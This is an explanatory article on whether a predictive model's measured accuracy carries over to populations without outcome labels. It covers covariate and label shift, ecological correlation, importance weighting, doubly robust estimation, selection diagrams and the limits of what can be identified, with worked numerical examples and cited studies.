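# Transporting predictive models and evaluation results to groups without ground truth

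## Using a model where its accuracy cannot be checked

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a person, household or place, called covariates, to estimate something not yet recorded, such as whether a patient will die within a month, how poor a village is, or how a pupil would do in a mathematics test. Analysts measure the model's accuracy by comparing its estimates with the true outcomes, called ground truth or labels, in a source population where labels exist. Organisations then use the model for a target population, where labels are few or absent. For example, a health service checks a risk score on a national sample and then gives it to one district hospital. A statistics office fits a poverty model to a national survey and publishes figures for single towns. A company tests a language model on one collection of requests and releases it to users who ask for other things. Transportability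 is the question of whether the measured accuracy carries over to the target population, or whether an analyst can correct for the difference.

Most models are used where their accuracy cannot be checked, and the usual test does not help much. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) distinguish testing, where the outcomes are known, from deployment, where they are typically unavailable when the model makes a prediction. The usual test fits the model to a random part of the labelled data and scores it on the rest. Because a random split makes the two parts alike, the score describes only the source population.

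A model's accuracy can change a great deal when it is applied to a new group. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines models that read electrocardiograms for signs of acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions in which blood flow to the heart suddenly drops. The researchers trained the models on patients whom doctors had chosen to test, then evaluated them on patients whom doctors had never tested, using major cardiac events in the next thirty days as the outcome. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a patient who has the event gets a higher score than one who does not; 0.5 is chance. Models for three categories of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model for unstable angina had an AUC of 0.310, so higher scores went with lower risk, and a broad model for the whole syndrome was barely better than chance at 0.517. The paper's explanation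 is that the models learned misleading associations from patients whom doctors had sent for testing even though their electrocardiograms showed little. The models had already differed a good deal in internal validation on the source data, which gave some warning.

### Which kind of accuracy, and which kind of move

The AUC measures discrimination, meaning whether the model ranks higher-risk people above lower-risk ones. Calibration is whether the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20% of people given a 20% risk have it. Halving every predicted risk would ruin a model's calibration but leave its ranking unchanged. A model used in a new place can therefore keep one of these properties and lose the other.

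*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024), a review of clinical prediction models, includes a study by Reps, who fitted models on separate healthcare databases, combined them, and tested the combination on a database not used in the fitting. Reps repeated this for each of five databases. The combined models ranked patients in the unseen database better, but their predicted probabilities still fitted it poorly.

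Ploddi and colleagues also distinguish generalisability from transportability, two words that many writers use loosely. Generalisability is a model's ability to keep its performance in a target population that includes the development population as a non-random part. Transportability is the same ability in a target population that is wholly separate from the development population. If developers build a heart-disease model on adults in Manchester hospitals, using it in all UK hospitals is a question of generalisability, and using it on people who visit a family doctor is a question of transportability. Gruber and colleagues use transportability more broadly, for a model that an analyst can apply in another environment without bias, which covers both cases.

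The review is mainly about how developers might build such robustness in from the start. It included 18 of the 1,761 articles found. Some of the methods rely on data. Developers can fit the model to records from several places to dilute local patterns, or weight the source patients so that their mix resembles the target's. Other methods rely on causal knowledge. Piccininni, for instance, proposed using only causes of the outcome as covariates, not its consequences, on the ground that the probability of an effect given its cause is the same everywhere. This doesn't work for diagnosis, where doctors infer a disease from its consequences, the symptoms. Tailoring a model to a particular target requires at least covariate data from that target, and the causal methods require a correct diagram of what causes what, which is a strong assumption. The review can't be used to estimate how often models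 fail in new places, because it excluded papers that only validated an existing model.

Neither of the review's two definitions fits a national model that a ministry applies to one district, because the target population is part of the source population. Applying a model to smaller units within one population raises a separate problem, even if neither the people nor the model changes. It is therefore not necessarily safer than applying the model to an outside population, although the district's residents belong to the population in which the model did well.

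In a hypothetical country with two regions of equal population, the mean outcome is 20 in one region and 60 in the other. Within each region, outcomes have a standard deviation of 5, or a variance of 25. Each regional mean is 20 away from the national mean of 40, so the variance between regions is 20² = 400 and the total variance is 425. A model that predicts the regional mean for each person explains 400/425, or 94%, of the national variance. Within either region, the model predicts the same value for everyone, so it explains none of the variance there.

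The typical error is 5 both nationally and in each region, but the variation that the model could explain is smaller within a region. This doesn't matter to somebody who only needs each outcome to within about ten units, and they can rely on the national result. But the model doesn't help somebody who wants to find the worst-off people in the poorer region.

A model that explains most of the national variance can even be misleading within regions. Suppose a second model gets the regional means right but reverses each person's deviation from them, so that it ranks people within each region backwards. In a region with a mean of 20, it predicts 17 for a person whose true value is 23. Its errors are twice each person's distance from the regional mean and have a variance of 100, yet it still explains 325/425, or 76%, of the national variance. An analyst with only the national figure would have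 no reason to suspect the reversal. The same problem arises in poverty mapping when a model that separates rich regions from poor ones is used to rank the villages inside them.

Milder versions of this problem occur in real data. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) sorted Dutch heart patients by how closely they resembled the patients used to develop a model that predicts death after a valve implant. In some settings, the model's overall performance looked acceptable, but it performed worse in particular subgroups by enough to matter clinically. In other subgroups, its performance matched the original validation.

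### Correlations between groups and between individuals

Social scientists faced this problem long before machine learning, in a form where the model comes from group averages. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), W. S. Robinson computed the same correlations from the 1930 United States census for persons aged ten and over, for the 48 states, and for the Census Bureau's nine geographic divisions.

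| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Nine divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black / percentage Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born / percentage foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For race the sign agrees and the size is badly off. For birthplace even the sign is wrong. About 9.9% of foreign-born people in the census counts were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate. (Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian reported in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data, and that the state correlation for birthplace should be −0.46. The reversal stands.)

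The group figures leave out the number an analyst would need, which is how many Black residents were illiterate. In New England's population of 6.7 million, 76,000 residents aged ten and over were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals give the two percentages used in the group correlation, but they would be the same whether all 76,000 Black residents were illiterate or none were. The census also counted the illiterate Black residents and found 4,000.

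Robinson also gave the exact relation between the levels. With the terms rearranged, it reads

$$r = \eta_X\,\eta_Y\,r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\;r_w$$

where $r$ is the correlation across all individuals, $r_e$ is the correlation between group averages, weighted by group size, and $r_w$ is the average correlation within groups. The two $\eta$ terms run from 0 to 1 and measure how strongly each variable clusters by area. The two-region example is an extreme case. Let $X$ be the first model's prediction. It varies only between regions, so $\eta_X = 1$ and the within-region term drops out. The group averages line up perfectly, so $r_e = 1$, and $r = \eta_Y = \sqrt{400/425} = 0.97$, whose square is the 94% from before. The formula leaves $r_w$ free, and $r_w$ is what anyone working inside a region needs to know.

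Robinson concluded that group correlations cannot stand in for individual ones. Many readers wrongly inferred that individual data are sufficient. In *Response*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalysed illiteracy in the same census with a model that had both an individual and a state level. The racial and immigrant make-up of the states could not explain the large differences in illiteracy between them, and school segregation laws had strong effects. A model that predicted illiteracy from race and birthplace alone would presumably have overestimated it in some states and underestimated it in others, even if fitted to data on individuals. A Harvard Medical School article on the reanalysis gives another example, from the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did better in regions with more Black residents, although Black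 voters were less likely to vote for him. White voters must have responded to where they lived, which data on individual characteristics would omit unless somebody thought to record it.

### Three ways populations can differ

Here $x$ denotes the covariates, $y$ the outcome, $p$ the source and $q$ the target. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the standard cases in these symbols.

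Under covariate shift, the distribution of the covariates changes, $q(x) \neq p(x)$, but the distribution of the outcome given the covariates stays the same, $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a photographer who trains a model on animal pictures from European cities and zoos and then uses it on safari. Giraffes will be far more common there, but a picture of a giraffe deserves the same label in both places. They add that zebras would be a different case if the training pictures had none.

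In label shift, the outcomes become more or less common, $q(y) \neq p(y)$, but the distribution of covariates given each outcome stays the same, $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. For example, an illness may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) relaxes this assumption by letting the illness's prevalence change by different amounts at different ages, as long as the distribution of symptoms given illness status and age stays the same.

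The remaining case, often called concept shift, is a change in the relation between covariates and labels, so that $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$. The strict definition also requires the distribution of covariates to stay the same. For example, statistical institutes sort people's descriptions of their jobs into official categories. According to figures that Gruber and colleagues cite, experts from different institutes chose the same category for 57% of jobs, while two experts from the same institute agreed on about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. The same description can get a different category because the institutes have different habits, so a model trained at one is not transportable to another.

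Ploddi and colleagues at one point describe equal $p(y \mid x)$ in both populations as "no covariate shift", although the standard definition of covariate shift requires that equality.

Covariate shift and label shift require different corrections, so it matters which one applies. Suppose that in the source 100 of every 1,000 people are ill, and a blood marker flags 90 of them along with 90 of the 900 healthy people, so half the flagged people are ill. In the target nobody knows who is ill, and the marker flags 140 in every 1,000, which fits both kinds of shift equally well. Under covariate shift, a flagged person is as likely to be ill as before, so 70 of the 140 flagged people are ill, and about 80 in 1,000 are ill overall. Under label shift, the marker still flags 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, so only 50 in 1,000 are ill, and a flagged person's chance of illness is 32% instead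 of 50%.

*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) compares these two assumptions and a third, which holds an odds ratio constant. It takes the frequency of the illness in the target group from an outside source. A reliable figure for that frequency would help to decide between 80 and 50 here, but often there isn't one.

### What evidence can offer without labels

*Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) lists the available methods by the data and assumptions they require. Ordinary validation uses outcomes from the target population, so it need not assume that the target resembles the source. Without those outcomes, a method can give a single figure for accuracy only under an assumption, most often that people with the same covariates have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations. An analyst who instead allows the populations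 to differ up to some limit must choose that limit, and gets a range of possible accuracy values.

Statistical tests can detect a difference in the distribution of covariates between the two populations. Tests that use only covariates cannot detect a change in how covariates relate to outcomes, but even a few labels from the target population make more tests possible. In a simulation, the researcher invents the population, knows every outcome and hides the outcomes from the method being tested. This is a good way to learn how badly a method fails when its assumptions are false, but it does not show whether they are false in a particular district.

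Checking a transported model's accuracy requires real outcomes, which either arrive later or were available all along but left out when the model was fitted. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) used the second approach with school tests in Belgium, where scores existed for both Flanders and Wallonia. A model trained on Flemish pupils tended to predict higher mathematics scores for Walloon pupils than a model trained in Wallonia did. Such checks are the most direct evidence available, but they cover particular places, and applying their result to a third region is itself a form of transport.

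Controlled experiments are suitable when testers can set the conditions. In AI safety tests, for example, researchers can give the same model the same task, change only the software around it, and attribute any change in the score to that software. Real use may still differ in conditions nobody thought to vary. Developers can also write down forecasts before release and check them afterwards, which prevents an analyst from picking a method after seeing which one would have worked. However, they can check these forecasts only once people are already using the system.

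## When accuracy in the target can be calculated from source labels

An analyst can sometimes calculate a model's accuracy in a target population without labels from it. Suppose a model errs on 5% of younger people and 20% of older people in a source population that is 80% younger and 20% older. Its overall error rate there is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. The target population is 30% younger and 70% older. If the model errs as often within each age group in the target as in the source, the analyst needs only people's ages from the target to calculate its error rate there, which is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%.

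*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) gives the conditions under which such a calculation is valid for any set of covariates. The data are a source sample with covariates and outcomes, and a separate target sample with covariates only. This is common in medicine, where administrative records may cover all of a health system's patients but lack the outcome, because measuring it requires a specialised assessment.

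### The two conditions and the calculation

As before, $x$ denotes the covariates, $y$ the outcome, $p$ the source and $q$ the target. The first condition is conditional exchangeability:

$$q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } q(x) > 0.$$

In words, people with the same covariates have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations. This is the part that stays fixed under covariate shift. The second condition is overlap, also called positivity:

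$$p(x) > 0 \quad \text{whenever } q(x) > 0.$$

Every kind of person found in the target must also have some chance of appearing in the source. The reverse isn't necessary, so if the source includes children and the target doesn't, the analyst can ignore the children's data.

When a ministry applies a national model to one district, overlap is usually the easier condition to meet, because the district's residents belong to the national population. Conditional exchangeability is more doubtful, because it requires residents to have the same distribution of outcomes as people elsewhere in the country with the same recorded covariates. It fails if the district affects outcomes in ways the covariates don't capture.

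Let $L$ be the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about one person. It could be 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The analyst wants the average loss in the target, $E_q[L]$. Under the two conditions,

$$E_q[L] = E_q\big[\,E_q[L \mid X]\,\big] = E_q\big[\,E_p[L \mid X]\,\big].$$

The first equality splits the average into two stages, first within each kind of person and then across kinds. The second replaces the target's average loss for each kind of person with the source's. Conditional exchangeability allows this because the loss depends only on a person's outcome and covariates, and overlap guarantees that the source average exists for every kind of person in the target. The analyst can then estimate the right-hand side, as in the 15.5% calculation, by using source labels for the inner average and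 target covariates for the outer one.

There is an equivalent expression that uses weights. Writing the outer average as a sum (or an integral, for continuous covariates) and multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ gives

$$\sum_x q(x)\,E_p[L \mid x] = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,E_p[L \mid x] = E_p\big[w(X)\,L\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The importance weights $w(x)$ make the labelled source sample resemble the target. In the example, a younger person gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and an older person gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Among 1,000 people from the source, the model makes 40 errors on the 800 younger people and 40 on the 200 older people. The weighted number of errors is 40 × 0.375 + 40 × 3.5 = 155, which is again 15.5% of 1,000.

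With one covariate, these weights are easy to compute. With thirty, it is very hard to estimate $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ separately, but Bayes's rule provides a way around this:

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\propto\; \frac{\Pr(\text{target} \mid x)}{\Pr(\text{source} \mid x)}.$$

The analyst pools the two samples and fits an ordinary classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict which sample each person came from. Each source person's weight is the odds that someone with their covariates belongs to the target sample. To estimate the target error, the analyst adds up the weighted losses of the source people and divides by the number of people in the target sample.

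Suppose the target sample has 150 younger and 350 older people. The odds are 150/800 = 0.1875 for younger people and 350/200 = 1.75 for older people. The weighted errors total 40 × 0.1875 + 40 × 1.75 = 77.5, and dividing by 500 gives 15.5% again. A target sample twice as large with the same age mix would double both the odds and the divisor, so the estimate would stay the same. Steingrimsson and colleagues prove that this works generally when researchers draw the two samples separately, even if the fraction sampled from each population is unknown.

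The prediction model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. Its predictions are used only to compute the losses, which the analyst can do even for a crude model or a commercial one whose workings are hidden. The relation between covariates and outcomes must be the same in the source and target, but the model doesn't have to have captured it. The result covers any measure that averages a loss over people, including the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and an outcome coded 0 or 1. The AUC compares pairs of people, so these formulas don't apply to it directly.

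### Which differences between populations matter

Age mattered in the example because both the model's error rate differed by age and the age mix differed between the populations. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a covariate $Z$, such as age here, a prediction error modifier if the model's expected loss $E_p[L \mid Z = z]$ varies with $z$. If the model had erred on 8% of each age group, its error rate in the target would have been 8% whatever the age mix.

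Whether a covariate is a prediction error modifier depends on the model and the loss. A covariate may strongly predict the outcome without being a modifier, if the model is equally accurate at all its values. Adding a term to the model can also stop a covariate from being a modifier. Analysts can look for modifiers using only source labels, by checking whether the error varies with each covariate, and then compare how the modifiers are distributed in the two populations.

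A model's error in the source population can underestimate or overestimate its error in the target. In an artificial example with one covariate, Steingrimsson and colleagues made both the squared error and the probability of belonging to the target rise with that covariate. The mean squared error was 0.47 in the source and 0.74 in the target. If the populations were swapped, the source figure would overestimate the error in the target.

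Conditional exchangeability concerns the whole distribution of outcomes, and it may seem enough for people with the same covariates to have the same average outcome. That does suffice for fitting a correct model of the average, but not for transporting its squared error. For a prediction $g(x)$,

$$E\big[(Y - g(x))^2 \mid x\big] = \operatorname{Var}(Y \mid x) + \big(E[Y \mid x] - g(x)\big)^2.$$

Equal averages guarantee only that the second term is the same in both populations. Suppose a model predicts an income of 30 for a certain kind of household, and the true average is 30 in both populations. In the source, half of these households have 28 and half have 32, so the mean squared error is 4. In the target, half have 20 and half have 40, so the mean squared error is 100. No weighting of source households would reveal this difference. The problem doesn't arise for outcomes coded 0 or 1, because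 their variance, $\mu(1-\mu)$, depends only on their mean, $\mu$.

### A simulation in which the answer is known

Steingrimsson and colleagues tested the weighting method on simulated data. They drew a covariate $X$ uniformly between 0 and 10 and set the outcome to $1 + X + 0.5X^2$ plus noise that grew with $X$. The log-odds of belonging to the source were $1.5 - 0.3X$, so people with high values of $X$ were more common in the target. Each of the 10,000 runs had 1,000 people, half for fitting the model and half for testing it. The correct model included the $X^2$ term and the wrong model left it out. They fitted each model to the source data with and without the importance weights.

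| Model | Fitting | True error in target | Estimate from source only | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Unweighted | 45.8 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| Correct | Weighted | 46.2 | 22.8 | 46.2 |
| Wrong | Unweighted | 66.3 | 34.5 | 66.3 |
| Wrong | Weighted | 58.0 | 43.6 | 57.9 |

The figures are mean squared errors. The correct model's error in the target was about twice the error estimated from the source, because the target had more people whose outcomes were noisy and therefore hard to predict. The weighted estimate was almost equal to the actual target error in every row.

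Weighting can also help when fitting the model, if the model is wrong. A wrong model cannot fit both low and high values of $X$ well, and weighting improves its fit for the people who are common in the target. This reduced its error in the target from 66.3 to 58.0. Weighting does not help a correct model, and slightly increased its error, from 45.8 to 46.2, because weighting discards some information.

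An analyst who chose between the two wrong models by their error in the source would pick the unweighted one, because its error there is 34.5 and the weighted model's is 43.6, but the unweighted model does worse in the target. Cross-validation, the standard procedure for choosing among models or settings by repeatedly fitting on part of the data and scoring on the rest, can lead to the same mistake. Steingrimsson and colleagues recommend applying the weights there too.

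These results come from favourable conditions. Both assumptions held by construction, and the researchers estimated the weights using the correct form of logistic regression, which analysts don't know in practice.

### Doubly robust estimates

The first of the two expressions for target error requires a model of the loss, which predicts how large the error will be for a person with given covariates. The second requires a model of membership, which predicts whether a person belongs to the source or the target. If an analyst uses only one of these models and it is wrong, the estimate is biased.

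Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, combine them. Let $\hat h(x)$ be the predicted loss, $\hat o(x)$ the estimated odds of belonging to the target, and $n_q$ the number of people in the target sample. Their estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n_q}\left[\;\sum_{\text{target}} \hat h(x_i) \;+\; \sum_{\text{source}} \hat o(x_i)\,\big(L_i - \hat h(x_i)\big)\right].$$

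The first sum averages the predicted losses over the target. The second uses the source labels to measure the errors in the predicted losses and weights those errors to match the target.

The age example shows why one correct model is enough. Suppose an analyst predicts an error rate of 8% for everyone but has the right weights. The first part of the estimate is then 8%. In the source, the actual error rate is 3 points lower than predicted for younger people and 12 points higher for older people. Averaged with the target's age mix, the correction is 0.3 × (−3) + 0.7 × 12 = 7.5 points, which brings the total to 15.5%. Now suppose the analyst predicts the right error rate for each age group but gives everyone the same weight. The first part is already 15.5%, and the discrepancies average zero within each group, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate. If both are wrong, with a flat 8%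 and equal weights, the correction is 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 12 = 0 and the estimate stays at 8%.

Morrison and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulated datasets with ten covariates, where both the outcome and membership depended on squared terms that the wrong models omitted. The source-only estimate of the Brier score was 12% too low. Weighting with the wrong membership model gave an estimate 2.9% too low, and averaging predicted losses from the wrong outcome model gave one 9.4% too low. The doubly robust estimate was within 0.2% of the truth when only one model was wrong. When both were wrong, it was 6.4% too low, a larger error than from weighting alone with the same wrong membership model. An analyst who suspects that both models are poor therefore can't assume that combining them is safest.

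Flexible machine learning methods can avoid the problem of choosing a wrong form, but they converge slowly as the sample size $n$ grows, which normally makes the usual confidence intervals invalid. The doubly robust estimate can still support these intervals because its remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. If each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the product shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which is fast enough. In the simulation, the estimate was 1.1% too low when both models used a flexible curve-fitting method.

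The same researchers applied these methods to a model that predicts whether a smoker or recent ex-smoker will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. The source data came from the 25,825 participants with complete data in the CT group of the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American trial that compared CT scans with chest X-rays. The target population was everyone in the United States who would have met the trial's entry criteria. The sample from this population was 189 eligible people from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which is designed to represent Americans living outside institutions. NHANES doesn't follow people over time, so there was no outcome data for this sample.

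About 6% of trial participants hadn't finished high school, compared with 36% of the eligible population, and 48% were current smokers, compared with 62%. The researchers also adapted their formulas to the survey's design, since NHANES deliberately samples some groups more heavily than others. Weighting gave a Brier score of 0.052 in the target, while the predicted-loss and doubly robust methods both gave 0.049. All three scores were substantially higher (worse) than the score from the trial data alone.

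Nobody can check these figures, because the target outcomes don't exist. The researchers therefore ran a second exercise entirely within the trial, with a positive first scan as the outcome. They split the participants into an artificial source and target with different covariates, and hid the target's outcomes. The source-only estimate was about 11% too high, while the three adjusted estimates were within 1% of the score calculated from the hidden outcomes. But the split depended only on recorded covariates, so conditional exchangeability held automatically. The exercise supports the calculations but doesn't test whether that assumption holds for the national population. People who volunteer for a trial may be healthier than others with the same age, education and smoking history, and double robustness doesn't correct for that. Everyone in the source also got CT scans, which affect how many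 cancers doctors find, so the estimate is most relevant to a target population that would get scans too.

### When a few people carry most of the weight

Overlap can hold in principle and still be too thin to be useful. If older people are rare in the source, the few who are there get very large weights and the estimate depends heavily on what happened to them. A common approximation from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, expresses the cost as an effective sample size:

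$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision. If all the weights are equal, it is the actual number of people. In the example with 1,000 source people, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5² = 2,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,562.5, or about 390. If only 20 of the 1,000 people had been older, each of them would have had a weight of 35, and the effective sample size would have been about 41.

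Kish's formula doesn't account for any relationship between the weights and the losses, so it can overstate the effective sample size. Here, the people with large weights also have the most variable losses. If we account for this and treat the target's age mix as known, the 1,000 source labels give about as much precision as 330 labels from the target. The standard error of the 15.5% estimate is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for 1,000 target labels.

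Weighting also reduced precision in the lung-screening results. The standard error was 0.0075 for weighting, 0.0067 for the doubly robust estimate and 0.0049 for the average of predicted losses. Averaging predicted losses is the most precise because it relies on the loss model, rather than weights, to fill in for people who are rare in the source. If that model is wrong, the estimate will be wrong despite its small standard error. Part of the uncertainty comes from having only 189 people to describe the target, and a larger trial wouldn't remove it.

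Analysts can use the membership model to detect poor overlap early. If some people's estimated probabilities of belonging to the target population are near 0 or 1, those people have few counterparts in the other population. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* recommends that analysts then consider restricting their predictions to people with adequate overlap. The resulting accuracy figure is supported by data, but it no longer covers the whole target population.

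### Which covariates would suffice

The results so far depend on having the right covariates, which can differ from the model's inputs. For example, a risk score might use only age and smoking history, while conditional exchangeability holds only among people with the same age, smoking history and education. The analyst can then weight by all three if both samples record them.

To decide which covariates belong on the list, the analyst has to think about why the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed selection diagrams to show these differences. A selection diagram starts from an ordinary causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations, the analyst adds a square with an arrow pointing to that variable. If a variable has no square, the analyst is assuming that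 the process that produces it is the same in both populations. Putting a square on every variable would mean that the populations have nothing in common, and no result could carry over.

Pearl and Bareinboim were mainly interested in the effects of treatments, as when a trial takes place in Los Angeles and policymakers want to know what the treatment would do in New York. They note that the method can also help with purely statistical findings. For a prediction model, the covariates suffice if they block every path from a square to the outcome. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it from cause to effect, or that branches out from it as a common cause. If two arrows on the path meet head to head at a variable, the path starts out blocked, and holding that variable fixed opens it. For example, two coin tosses are unrelated, but if somebody reports that at least one came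 up tails, then learning that the first was heads settles the second. (For treatment effects, Pearl and Bareinboim apply a version of this test after deleting the arrows into the treatment, and call a set of covariates that passes it S-admissible.)

One of their examples involves language skills, which vary with age but have no effect of their own on the outcome. The example can be adapted to a model's error rate. Suppose a model errs on 10% of younger people and 30% of older people in both Los Angeles and New York, whatever their language skills. In Los Angeles, half the people are older, so the overall error rate is 20%. There, 20% of younger people and 80% of older people are proficient, so the error rate is 26% among proficient people and 14% among the rest. In New York, 68% of people are proficient. An analyst who has records of language skill but not of age would estimate the New York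 error rate at 0.68 × 26% + 0.32 × 14%, or about 22%.

New York could have reached 68% in at least two ways. The age mix might be the same as in Los Angeles, and people might learn earlier, so that 56% of younger people are proficient. The true error rate is then 20%, and the analyst would have done better to use the Los Angeles figure unadjusted. Or New Yorkers might be older, with 80% in the older group and the same link between age and skill as in Los Angeles. The true error rate is then 26%. The analyst's data are the same in both cases, and the estimate of 22% is wrong in each.

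In the first case, the square points to language skill, where its arrow meets the one from age. The path from the square through skill and age to the model's errors is blocked until the analyst adjusts for skill, so the adjustment itself causes the bias. In the second case, the square points to age, and only adjusting for age blocks the path. If both samples recorded age, weighting by it would give the right answer in both cases. Matching the populations on more covariates therefore isn't always better, and matching on a covariate that only stands in for the real cause can do harm.

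Sometimes no set of covariates is enough. If statistical institutes have different habits for classifying the same job descriptions, the square points directly at the label, and there is no covariate between them to adjust for. The analyst may also lack the background knowledge the method requires. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that knowing where two populations differ is more demanding than knowing the causal structure of one. But the diagram makes the assumption concrete enough for a subject expert to dispute. It is much easier to argue about whether New Yorkers learn languages earlier than about whether $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$.

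### Targets known only through averages

The formulas above require individual covariate records from the target, but privacy rules often prevent the release of such records. A registry might publish only the average tumour size and the percentage of patients over 60. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) uses figures like these to estimate the average outcome in the target. A model's error rate is also an average, so similar weights could be used to estimate it under the same two conditions.

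Entropy balancing, an existing technique, chooses weights for the source people that are as even as possible while making the weighted source averages equal the published target averages. In the age example, the single published figure "70% older" is enough to determine the weights of 0.375 and 3.5. With several covariates, the averages don't show how the covariates are related. Two populations can have the same share of older patients and the same average tumour size, but differ in whether the older patients have the large tumours.

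Entropy balancing is still reliable if either the logarithm of the true weight or the average outcome is a linear function of the covariates whose averages are available. Sheng and colleagues' method lets the analyst specify another form for the weights, including interactions between covariates, and accounts for sampling error in the published averages. In one simulation, the populations differed mainly in an interaction that the published averages didn't cover. With 1,000 people in each sample, the unadjusted source average was too low by 0.344, the entropy balancing estimate by 0.113, and the new method's estimate by less than 0.001. The 95% confidence intervals from entropy balancing contained the truth in only 66% of runs, compared with 84% for smaller samples, because larger samples narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to the truth. The new method's intervals contained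 the truth in 95% of runs, but the researchers had given it the correct interaction. When they gave it the wrong form in other simulations, it was about as biased as entropy balancing.

They also tried both methods on American breast cancer records with known outcomes. The source was 3,140 patients diagnosed in 2010 with median household incomes above $75,000, and the target was 1,395 patients diagnosed in 2015 with incomes below $40,000. Entropy balancing brought the estimated mortality over the first two years closer to the target's actual mortality, but left a gap. The researchers then considered three interactions with tumour size and tested statistically whether the resulting weights could reproduce the published averages. The test rejected all but the interaction with age (p = 0.26). With that interaction, the estimates came close to actual mortality, which lay within the confidence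 intervals.

This is encouraging, since the patients differed in income and year of diagnosis as well as in their tumours. But the test was weak, because the weights had seven adjustable parameters and had to satisfy eight constraints, which left only one constraint to check them against. The test also examines only the form of the weights, so passing it is no evidence that rich and poor patients with the same tumours have the same chance of survival.

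### Pupils with missing test scores

The main outcome in the Belgian school study, *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning*, was financial literacy. Flemish pupils had scores for it from PISA, the international school assessment, but Walloon pupils did not. The researchers estimated each pupil's probability of belonging to the Flemish sample, used the resulting weights to fit a model made of many small decision trees, and predicted the missing Walloon scores. The unweighted version of the model explained about 73% of the variance in scores in cross-validation on Flemish pupils, so this figure measures accuracy in the source.

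The weighted and unweighted models performed almost equally well, which the researchers took as a hint that covariate shift was not a severe problem here. Another explanation, which follows from their own theory, is that a model only has to learn how scores depend on covariates to predict the score of a pupil whose covariates are known, and a flexible model can learn this from Flemish pupils without weights. The correct model in the simulation by Steingrimsson and colleagues likewise gained nothing from weighted fitting, even though its error doubled between source and target. So the similar performance of the two Belgian models doesn't show that the regions are alike, and it isn't evidence either way about whether Flemish and Walloon pupils with the same covariates would get the same scores. The gap between the Flemish and Walloon models' mathematics predictions gives some reason to doubt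 that they would.

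## What cannot be known without assumptions

The 15.5% error rate calculated for the target with more older people depends on the model being wrong about older people equally often in both populations. If the model is wrong about 35% of older people in the target instead of 20%, the true error rate there is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 35% = 26%. The analyst has the same data in either case, labelled records from the source and ages from the target, so any calculation from these data gives the same answer. A bigger target sample wouldn't help, because it would only add more ages.

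Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that this problem is general. An analyst who knows the source distribution $p(x, y)$ and the target's covariate distribution $q(x)$ exactly can calculate the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if their assumptions about the shift leave just one possible $q(y \mid x)$.

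One direction of the proof is easy, because $q(x)$ and $q(y \mid x)$ together determine the error rate. For the other direction, suppose two versions of $q(y \mid x)$ remain possible, and they give different chances of illness for some kinds of people. A classifier can predict "well" wherever the first version gives the higher chance of illness and "ill" wherever it gives the lower one. For every kind of person where the versions differ, this classifier errs more often under the first version than under the second. Its error rate therefore differs between the two, although the analyst's data are identical.

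Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that if the covariates have the same distribution in both populations, an analyst who looks only at them will estimate no change in performance, however much the labels have changed.

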